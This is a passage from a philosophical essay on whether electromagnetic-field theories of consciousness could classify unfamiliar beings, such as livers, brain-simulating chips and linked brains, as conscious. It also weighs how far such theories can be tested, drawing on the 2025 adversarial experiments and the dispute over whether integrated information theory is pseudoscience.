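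Keppler's theory is in more trouble here. It measures the quantity of consciousness by how far the local zero-point field departs from complete disorder, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here *qᵢ* is the probability of each state in the disordered field and *pᵢ* is its probability in the actual one. Suppose the timing of a vibration can fall into eight equal slots. If all eight are equally likely, D is 0. If the brain restricts the timing to two equally likely slots, D is ln 4, or about 1.4, and if it confines it to one, D is ln 8, or about 2.1. The most rigid order therefore gets the highest score. If the extreme synchrony of a seizure carries over to the zero-point field, the patient would have more consciousness than an ordinary waking person. Keppler could reply that the transfer does not happen. He could also reply that the experience is plentiful but simple,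 which is consistent with his treating complexity as a separate matter, though few neurologists would find that attractive.

### The liver

Rouleau and Levin's *Brains and Where Else?* examines popular current theories of consciousness and concludes that the focus on brains owes more to convention and a lack of imagination than to anything in the theories. According to a reader of the paper who commented on the blog post *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism*, Rouleau and Levin went through some 20 theories, replaced the neural terms with generic ones, and checked whether each theory still made sense. The post itself reports that, on their view, we could regard the liver as conscious.

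The substitution shows that a theory's wording doesn't exclude the liver, but the liver still has to meet the generic condition. Even if global workspace theory is stated without the word "neuron", something in a liver would have to broadcast information to many specialised systems. The blog post adds that theorists never meant their conditions to stand alone, and assumed a creature with senses, a body that can act, and abilities such as memory. The author concedes, however, that the more of this background a theory requires, the fewer animals it will count as conscious. Someone who wants to include insects may find it hard to exclude everything else.

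The most obvious objection to the idea that our organs are conscious is that we don't feel our livers feeling anything. Levin gives a good answer when he says that we don't feel him being conscious either. If the liver were a separate subject, we would not expect to share its experiences, and it has no way to tell us about them. But this only removes evidence against the idea. His positive case is that we should apply our reasons for attributing consciousness to one another to organs too. However, other people resemble us in behaviour, brains and ancestry, and a liver shares at most a little of that. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* discusses evidence from Levin's laboratory that cells without neurons can act purposefully. It concludes that this evidence is far from showing that cells are conscious, and notes that the researchers do not claim it does.

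Most field theories set conditions for consciousness that a liver seems unlikely to meet. All living cells maintain a voltage across their membranes, and Nautilus' *The Link Between Bioelectricity and Consciousness* suggests that if field theories are right, the body's other bioelectric fields probably go with some kind of consciousness too. That follows if every such field counts. But liver cells don't fire as neurons do, so there is little reason to think that their field holds complex information. Even on Jones and Hunt's panpsychist reading of McFadden's theory, only the liver's particles would have experience, not the liver itself.

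Keppler's theory is the hardest to apply. In the brain, neurotransmitters such as glutamate resonate once their concentration passes a critical value. Liver cells also contain plenty of glutamate, which they use to process nitrogen. In *Taking Robots Beyond the Threshold of Awareness*, Keppler allows that other molecules might work as well. He also thinks the architecture of the cortex is designed to control the coupling. If that architecture is necessary, the theory excludes the liver. If it is only the brain's way of meeting a more general condition, someone would have to calculate whether liver tissue meets that condition.

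The gut is a more plausible candidate. It has its own nervous system, with hundreds of millions of neurons. *Gut consciousness* argues that integrated information theory and two other approaches each make the gut a possible subject, whose experience is dominated by bodily feeling and drives, while global workspace theory, strictly applied, does not. A useful classification should at least place the gut above the liver. All four field theories could probably justify this, but only by pointing to the gut's neurons, and theories that don't involve fields could do the same.

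### A chip that simulates a brain

Suppose engineers scan a person's brain and simulate it on a digital chip. The program tracks every neuron, solves Maxwell's equations for the brain's field, and calculates how the field nudges each neuron. When the simulated person sees a red ball, the program produces the words "I see a red ball".

Computationalists, who think that experience depends on the computation a system performs, would put the simulated brain in the same class as the original. Field theorists disagree, because they think a simulated field is a set of numbers, which the chip stores as voltages, and not an actual electromagnetic field. The chip does have a real field, but the layout of its circuits determines the shape of that field. Two neighbouring points of the simulated brain may be stored far apart and updated at different times. Cube Flipper, a panpsychist, concludes that the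 chip may well have some experience, but that it depends on the hardware and not on the program. A classification on this basis would put the simulated person in much the same class as a spreadsheet running on the same chip.

Cube Flipper adds that even if the chip's field had a rich experience, its words would not be reports of that experience. Digital circuits treat any voltage near zero as a 0 and any voltage near the supply level as a 1, so small disturbances don't change the output. According to McFadden, experience in a brain affects what we say through small disturbances from the field. McFadden also separates intelligence from consciousness. *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?* allows that neuronal networks, electronic circuits and insect colonies can all be intelligent. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (McFadden, 2025) describes the brain as a hybrid whose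 digital part works unconsciously.

Percy and colleagues say that McFadden's, Keppler's and the Fingelkurts brothers' theories all rule out complex consciousness in modern digital computers, because the machines dampen or shield their fields and do not sustain the relevant quantum states. For McFadden's theory, the point about dampening and shielding is weaker than it looks, because a chip's stray field still contains a great deal of information about what the chip is doing. Attackers have used such fields to recover secret encryption keys. The chip may therefore satisfy the condition for minimal awareness, but it clearly lacks a field that influences the computation in return. On McFadden's theory, then, it may be more accurate to say that the chip could be aware but its awareness could not affect what it does.

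If hardware is what matters, a machine's physical design is a better guide to whether it has experiences than its ability to talk like a person. Percy and colleagues suggest computers that calculate with interfering waves, such as networks of optical oscillators, as candidates under McFadden's theory, and brain simulations that run on analogue neurons as candidates under operational architectonics. For Keppler's theory, they suggest laboratory experiments that couple light strongly to matter, which might produce very simple experiences by accident. These are the clearest examples so far of unfamiliar candidates that qualify under a field theory but would probably be missed under other theories. McFadden leaves open whether some quantum computers feel anything, while Keppler excludes present ones because only a few of their components share a quantum state and they do not amplify the zero-point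 field.

### The simulation that talks about its feelings

The main objection to the hardware view is that the simulated person would talk about feelings they do not have. If the simulation is accurate, they will describe how red looks and complain of toothache, because every step that leads a real person to say these things has a counterpart in the program, including the field's effect on the neurons. No experience of red or toothache is needed to explain the simulated person's words. If, as Carroll argued, experience isn't needed to explain what real people say either, it is a strange coincidence that what we say about our experience is true.

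Cube Flipper has two replies to a reader who pressed this point. The first is that the simulation might not be accurate. If fields are continuous, no digital computer can calculate them exactly, and even if they aren't, the calculation could take an enormous amount of computing power. That may be so, but the objection doesn't require an exact copy. Brains are warm and constantly noisy, yet people still talk about their feelings. A simulation whose errors were smaller than this noise should talk about feelings too, even if it didn't use the same words.

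The second reply is that the chip would say all this, but words are not good evidence about systems very unlike ourselves. When the reader asked how anyone could know they were not in the chip's position, Cube Flipper answered that you can only look at your own experience and accept it. This is a reasonable answer to a sceptic, but it does not explain why people's words match their experience.

Field theorists can reply that the same output can have different causes. A sundial and a quartz clock may both show noon, but the sun causes only the sundial's reading. Likewise, the field in a person's brain could be part of the cause of their saying "I see red", even though a chip could produce the same sentence without it. The chip would produce it because its engineers copied a brain that had learned to talk about experiences by having them.

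This answer depends on the chip being a copy. If engineers instead simulated a whole planet where life evolved from simple cells into beings with language, and the simulation included the physics of fields, field theorists should expect those beings to invent words for experience and argue about why it exists, as we did. On the hardware view, neither they nor any of their ancestors would ever have had the experiences those words describe. Field theorists can accept this, but they then have to say that a whole civilisation could discover the hard problem of consciousness without having any of the experiences that raise it.

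*Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes a related argument about gradual brain replacement. It asks at what point consciousness would disappear if surgeons replaced neurons, one at a time, with artificial parts that do the same job. A sudden loss seems implausible when behaviour, memory and self-modelling all stay the same. Field theorists can reply that the outcome depends on whether the parts also produce the neurons' fields. If they do, the total field is unchanged and so is the experience. If they don't, the total field weakens with each replacement. With half of a synchronised group replaced, it would be about half as strong, and on McFadden's theory the remaining neurons would start to behave differently.

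The argument is harder to answer if each artificial part also calculates the missing field and reproduces its effect on the remaining neurons. Behaviour then stays the same while the real field gradually disappears. Either the patient's experience fades while they sincerely insist that it is as vivid as ever, or it stops at some particular replacement. McFadden would probably choose fading, since the field's influence comes in degrees.

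## Whether such a classification could be tested

Nobody could check whether the patient with artificial neurons still had any experience. Anyone who classifies beings by the experiences their fields should have will face the same problem, usually without verbal reports as evidence.

### Predicted elements and predicted experiences

When Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements in his periodic table, he left gaps, and in 1871 he predicted in detail the properties of three elements that would fill them. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered one of these, gallium, in 1875, when he examined the spectrum of a zinc ore and saw two violet lines that no known element produced. He measured gallium's density as 4.7 grams per cubic centimetre. Mendeleev had predicted 5.9 and suggested that the sample was impure. Lecoq de Boisbaudran purified more gallium, measured again and got 5.9.

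Spectroscopes and scales work the same way whether or not the periodic table is right, so they could have shown that nothing filled the gap in the table, or that gallium's density really was 4.7. Mendeleev was wrong about two other elements, both lighter than hydrogen, which he proposed early in the twentieth century and nobody has found.

Suppose a field law implied that a certain pattern in a plasma has a faint, pleasant experience. Physicists might well find the pattern, but no instrument would show whether it had any experience, pleasant or not. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) point out in *Consciousness science* that there is no direct test for consciousness even in dogs, though few people doubt that dogs have experiences. Doctors face the same problem with pain. Love (2026) writes in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* that no biological marker can prove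 or disprove that someone is in pain, and that the patient's own report is still the gold standard.

Reports can help researchers test for consciousness in some people who cannot give them. Some people with severe brain injuries show no sign of awareness, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch says in Beshara Magazine's *Christof Koch* (2026) that about a quarter of them are conscious. *Expanding the Mind (Literally)* (Chipkin, 2022) mentions one way to look for consciousness in such patients, which is to apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and measure how complex the response is. Researchers calibrated this measure on people who could say, then or later, whether they had been conscious, so the test relies on those reports when it is applied to similar brains that cannot produce one. A patient who recovers can sometimes confirm the result.

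### Three claims

A field-based classification depends on three claims, which differ greatly in how far anyone could test them:

1. Fields matter to human consciousness.
2. A particular law correctly links the form of a person's field to the character of their experience.
3. The same law holds in systems that are nothing like a brain.

Researchers could test whether electromagnetic fields matter to experience by cancelling the field in a volunteer's cortex, at least if McFadden is right that the field affects what people say and do.

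Researchers can test a law linking the field to experience as far as people can report their experiences. For example, they could record the field in a volunteer's visual cortex, use the law to predict which colour the volunteer is seeing and which other colours will look most like it, and write the predictions down before asking. A bad law would soon fail. But even if a law passed, rival laws based on the neurons that produce the field would predict the same reports.

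The claim that the law holds far from brains is the one a classification needs, and there are no reports to test it with. Consider two laws. According to the first, any field with a certain form has a certain experience. According to the second, it has that experience only if neurons produce the field. Evidence changes the odds between two such laws as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | first law) / P(evidence | second law)

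Here P(evidence | first law) is how probable the evidence would be if the first law were true. Both laws predict every human report equally well, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many people researchers study. The laws make different predictions about plasmas and radio transmitters, but nobody can get the evidence to test those. That leaves only considerations such as simplicity for choosing between the laws.

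### Goff's science of experience

Philip Goff thinks the usual idea of scientific evidence is too narrow. In his 2019 book *Galileo's Error*, he proposes a science whose practitioners would accept that experience is real and treat each person's immediate awareness of their own experience as evidence no less basic than the results of observation and experiment. They would also reject dualism, place experience in the inner nature of matter, and try to explain human and animal experience in terms of simpler forms of experience in basic matter.

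Treating experience as a datum is reasonable, and psychologists already do something like it when they ask people which colours look alike. People can also use their own experience to reject a theory, such as one implying that they feel nothing while awake. But each person has this datum only about themselves. Goff's experience shows him that his own brain is accompanied by experience, but he has no comparable datum about an electron, a liver or another person.

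Nearly everyone except illusionists accepts that phenomenal consciousness exists, so its existence doesn't favour panpsychism over dualism. Critics object that panpsychism makes no additional predictions, and Goff largely concedes this. Love asks how, and "from what perspective", anyone would state, test or confirm the psychophysical laws that panpsychists propose.

Field theorists can answer this question better than panpsychists in general, because a specific field law makes predictions about people. Panpsychism is compatible with any such law or with none, so a field law's success or failure would be little evidence for or against it. Support for a classification would have to come from the law itself.

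Love goes further and argues that the whole project is a category error, because scientists describe the world from no particular point of view and experience exists only from a particular one. He recommends replacing "consciousness" with "the Meaning of Life" in any scientific claim to see whether it sounds absurd. This test proves little, because an anaesthetist can remove a patient's experience with a measured dose and restore it an hour later, which nobody can do with the Meaning of Life. Love accepts that scientists can study how anaesthetics abolish experience, so he disagrees with field theorists mainly about whether such findings could ever settle which other systems have experience.

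He thinks people can still make sensible judgements by analogy with themselves, as they do about animals. He notes that decades of research on whether fish feel pain have changed opinions and policies without settling the question. Analogy gives some evidence about a fish, which has nerves that respond to injury and learns to avoid harm, but much less about a plasma.

### The adversarial tests of 2025

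*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that supporters of both theories designed with neutral researchers. They agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure, and the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that the back of the cortex would hold information about a picture for as long as the person saw it, and that areas there would stay synchronised for that whole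 time. Supporters of workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture appeared and another when it vanished.

Each side was partly right. Using activity at the back of the cortex, an algorithm could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy for about as long as the picture was shown. But the researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although the face was still in view. Using prefrontal activity, the algorithm was about 70% accurate, and only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The researchers also did not find the second burst, or any information about which particular face or object the person was seeing.

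Theorists can commit to predictions about consciousness that turn out to be wrong, but it is less clear how much a failed prediction damages a theory. Ferrante and colleagues did not say which theory was better, and they acknowledge that the missing synchronisation might reflect sparse sampling, since only 12 of the electrodes were in the earliest visual areas. They explain that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested claims about where in the brain it applies. A theorist can change those claims and keep the core. Nobody measured integrated information itself, because that would require recording every unit in the brain and then doing a calculation that Chipkin reports would take an astronomical amount of computing.

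Rival theories also share predictions. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, point out that some higher-order theories make the same prediction about the prefrontal cortex as workspace theory. Testing a shared prediction gives evidence for or against every theory that makes it. This is a particular problem for field theorists, because the neurons that a rival theory predicts will be active also produce the field. Distinguishing the two theories would require a result that the field theory predicts and the neural theory rules out.

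Cleeremans and colleagues cite a review in which only 7% of experiments on theories of consciousness tested more than one theory, and only 15% ended up challenging one. Researchers have still discarded some ideas, including the claim that consciousness is uniquely associated with rhythms of about 40 cycles a second, which is a reason not to base a field law on that rhythm alone.

All the participants in the 2025 study were people who could see the pictures clearly, so the results apply only to how human brains handle what people see. The next step is to study animals, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests in mice and non-human primates. Researchers will have to assume that a mouse experiences what it sees, which is reasonable, but the experiment can't also test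 that assumption.

### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023, after news coverage of this collaboration's first results, more than 100 academics signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The signatories included Daniel Dennett, Patricia Churchland and Bernard Baars, who devised global workspace theory. The letter objected that some interpretations of the theory imply that even plants may be conscious. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* quotes the signatories' view that, given the theory's "panpsychist commitments", the label should apply until "the theory as a whole" was testable. They argued that the experiment had tested only "hand-picked auxiliary components" that many other theories share.

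Requiring a theory to be tested as a whole is too strict. General relativity has implications for the inside of a black hole that nobody outside can check, and it is still accepted as science. But physicists have confirmed predictions of general relativity that its rivals did not make, such as how far the Sun bends starlight. The critics therefore have a stronger objection when they say that the tested components were not distinctive to the theory.

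In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, published in Nature Neuroscience, Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) pursued the charge that integrated information theory is unscientific. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness* that their theory starts from experience and explains its presence and quality in testable terms. They see the attack as a sign of crisis among those who think consciousness is a matter of computation. According to The New York Times (2025), they also wrote that the letter had "much fervor and little fact".

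Others were less interested in which side was right. In IAI's *No theory of consciousness is scientific*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel called the signatories irresponsible, partly because he feared that public infighting could destroy a young field. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) looked for lessons for the whole field.

This charge would be harder to answer for anyone who proposed a classification of unfamiliar experiencing beings. Claims about conscious plants are a by-product of integrated information theory, and a supporter can set them aside while studying brains. A classification consists almost entirely of such claims. Someone could consistently accept a field law as a scientific account of the human brain and regard the classification drawn from it as speculation.

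### Checking a theory from the inside

Max Hodak, whose company Science Corporation develops brain implants, hopes to avoid relying on reports. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *After Neuralink, Max Hodak is building something even wilder*, he thinks that to prove a theory of consciousness "you have to see it for yourself", using very large connections between brains and machines. He talks of "redrawing the border around a brain" to include a device, or four hemispheres instead of two.

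In Arena Magazine's *A Quest for Consciousness*, Hodak gives two reasons for thinking this possible. The first is that everyone already has two hemispheres, joined by a cable called the corpus callosum, yet experiences a single moment. The second is the case of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in 2006 with their skulls joined, who can reportedly see, feel and taste the same things. Hodak's company is developing an implant with living neurons that would grow into the brain and could eventually supply millions of connections. So far it has tested the implant in mice.

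Suppose Ann and Ben connect their brains to test a theory that predicts they will become one subject once the link has enough fibres. In a conversation published by Mind Matters (2025), Koch said that at first each would also see through the other's eyes, as if wearing augmented-reality glasses. Once the link passed the threshold, he said, a single new mind would replace them both.

Below the threshold, Ann would have new experiences, but they would not show her that Ben had any. Hodak's company makes a retinal implant that has restored some sight to 27 people with age-related vision loss. Nobody concluded from their new visual experiences that the chip had already been seeing. Ann's brain might likewise be producing her new experiences from Ben's signals.

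On Koch's account, neither Ann nor Ben would be there to see the result above the threshold. The new mind would know that it had a unified experience, and Ann and Ben might both remember it after the surgeons disconnected their brains. Qualia Computing's *A workable solution to the problem of other minds* (2015) attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik the objection that the link might only have enlarged Ann's mind. Her enlarged mind might have made up the impression that Ben had been conscious beforehand, and he could have been a zombie both before and after the link.

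The essay tries to answer this objection with a puzzle that supposedly only a conscious being could solve, such as arranging colours so that the distances between them match how different they look. The test has four steps:

1. Ann reads a secret puzzle just before the link, too late to solve it herself.
2. While they are joined, the merged mind states the puzzle and points to the colours in its shared experience, so that both halves know which colours the words refer to.
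3. The link is cut. Ben works on the puzzle alone, with no outside information, while Ann distracts herself.
4. They join again. If the merged mind remembers working out the solution, and Ann can check it against her own colours after they separate, Ben must have found it by comparing experiences.

The last inference is doubtful. GPT-4 matched people's colour judgements, presumably without seeing any colours, so a correct colour map isn't good evidence of experience. The essay also concedes that failing the test would not show that a being lacked consciousness. A liver or a plasma, for example, could not attempt the puzzle.

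Linking two brains could still provide new evidence. A merged mind could look at one tomato through two pairs of eyes and compare the reds side by side, which two separate people cannot do. If the two brains produced different field patterns for the same red, or the same pattern for different reds, that would count against a field law. The evidence would be about human brains, and it would rely on the assumption that joining them had not changed either red.

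A cable link between two brains would be less useful for settling whether fields or nerve signals unite an experience. Hodak thinks the corpus callosum shows that electrical pulses are enough, but on some field theories the linked brains would remain two subjects, each taking itself to be the only one. The pair would describe one scene and one train of thought either way, because what they say depends on the signals. Outside observers would have only these reports, the kind of evidence Hodak wanted to go beyond.

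Chipkin describes a more modest test of integrated information theory, planned by the psychologist Karim Jerbi and his student Jordan O'Byrne. An algorithm would guess from someone's brain activity what they were seeing in an ambiguous image, such as a face in a fractal, and change the image to match. The theory implies that if this loop were fast and rich enough, the device would become part of the person's consciousness. Participants would describe the experience, then watch a recording of the same images and compare. But on almost any theory, images that respond to a person's imagination should feel different from a recording. Jerbi said that a positive result would be strong support but not proof, and that a negative one might be due to a fault in either the theory or the equipment.

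### Extending a law beyond brains

Supporters of a field-based classification can reply that scientists extend laws beyond the cases they have tested. Astronomers, for example, assume that hydrogen in a distant galaxy behaves as it does in a laboratory. If a field law predicted people's reports of their experience in great detail, it would seem arbitrary to say that the law applies only inside the skull.

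The reply is right that an inference isn't unscientific just because nobody can check its conclusion directly. But light from the distant galaxy does arrive, and its spectrum could have shown that the assumption was wrong. Laws do sometimes fail when extended to new cases. Newton's law of gravity had passed many tests when astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was turning 43 arcseconds a century faster than the law predicted. They could detect that failure because they could see Mercury, but if a law of experience failed for livers or radio transmitters, nothing would look out of place.

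Physicists trust general relativity some way inside black holes, where they cannot check it, because they have tested it on systems as different as clocks, planets, pulsars and colliding black holes. Even so, they expect it to break down near the centre. By contrast, the cases available for testing a law of experience are nearly all human brains, with the same kinds of cells working at the same temperature and speed. A law that fitted all of them could depend on any of these shared features without anyone realising.

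Researchers can widen the range of cases somewhat by studying people who report afterwards on dreams, seizures or psychedelic drugs, studying people with devices in place of damaged tissue, and training animals to signal what they see. The checks become weaker with each step away from people who can talk. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues reported, in a paper with "sentience" in its title, that 800,000 human neurons in a dish had learned to play the video game Pong. Love objects that the neurons' skill at Pong cannot show whether they are sentient. A field law might give an answer, since the neurons produce fields, but researchers couldn't check it against a report from the neurons.

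The theories disagree about which similarities to the tested systems matter. To a computationalist, a chip that simulates a brain is closer to the tested cases than a slice of living cortex is, while to a field theorist the slice may be closer. So neither can argue that their law extends to a system because it resembles the tested ones without first assuming that the law is correct.

In an interview with Beshara Magazine, Koch says that if integrated information theory is correct, one can formally show that today's digital computers have little or no power over their own states, and so a language model feels nothing. Even if the derivation is flawless, it supports this conclusion no more strongly than the evidence supports the theory, which failed one of its most direct tests in people in 2025.

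A conclusion is more secure when rival laws that have passed the same tests all imply it. Several field theories imply that a chip simulating a brain has no complex experience, but they all assume that the physical field matters to experience. Computationalists reject that assumption, so the shared conclusion is weak evidence against their view.
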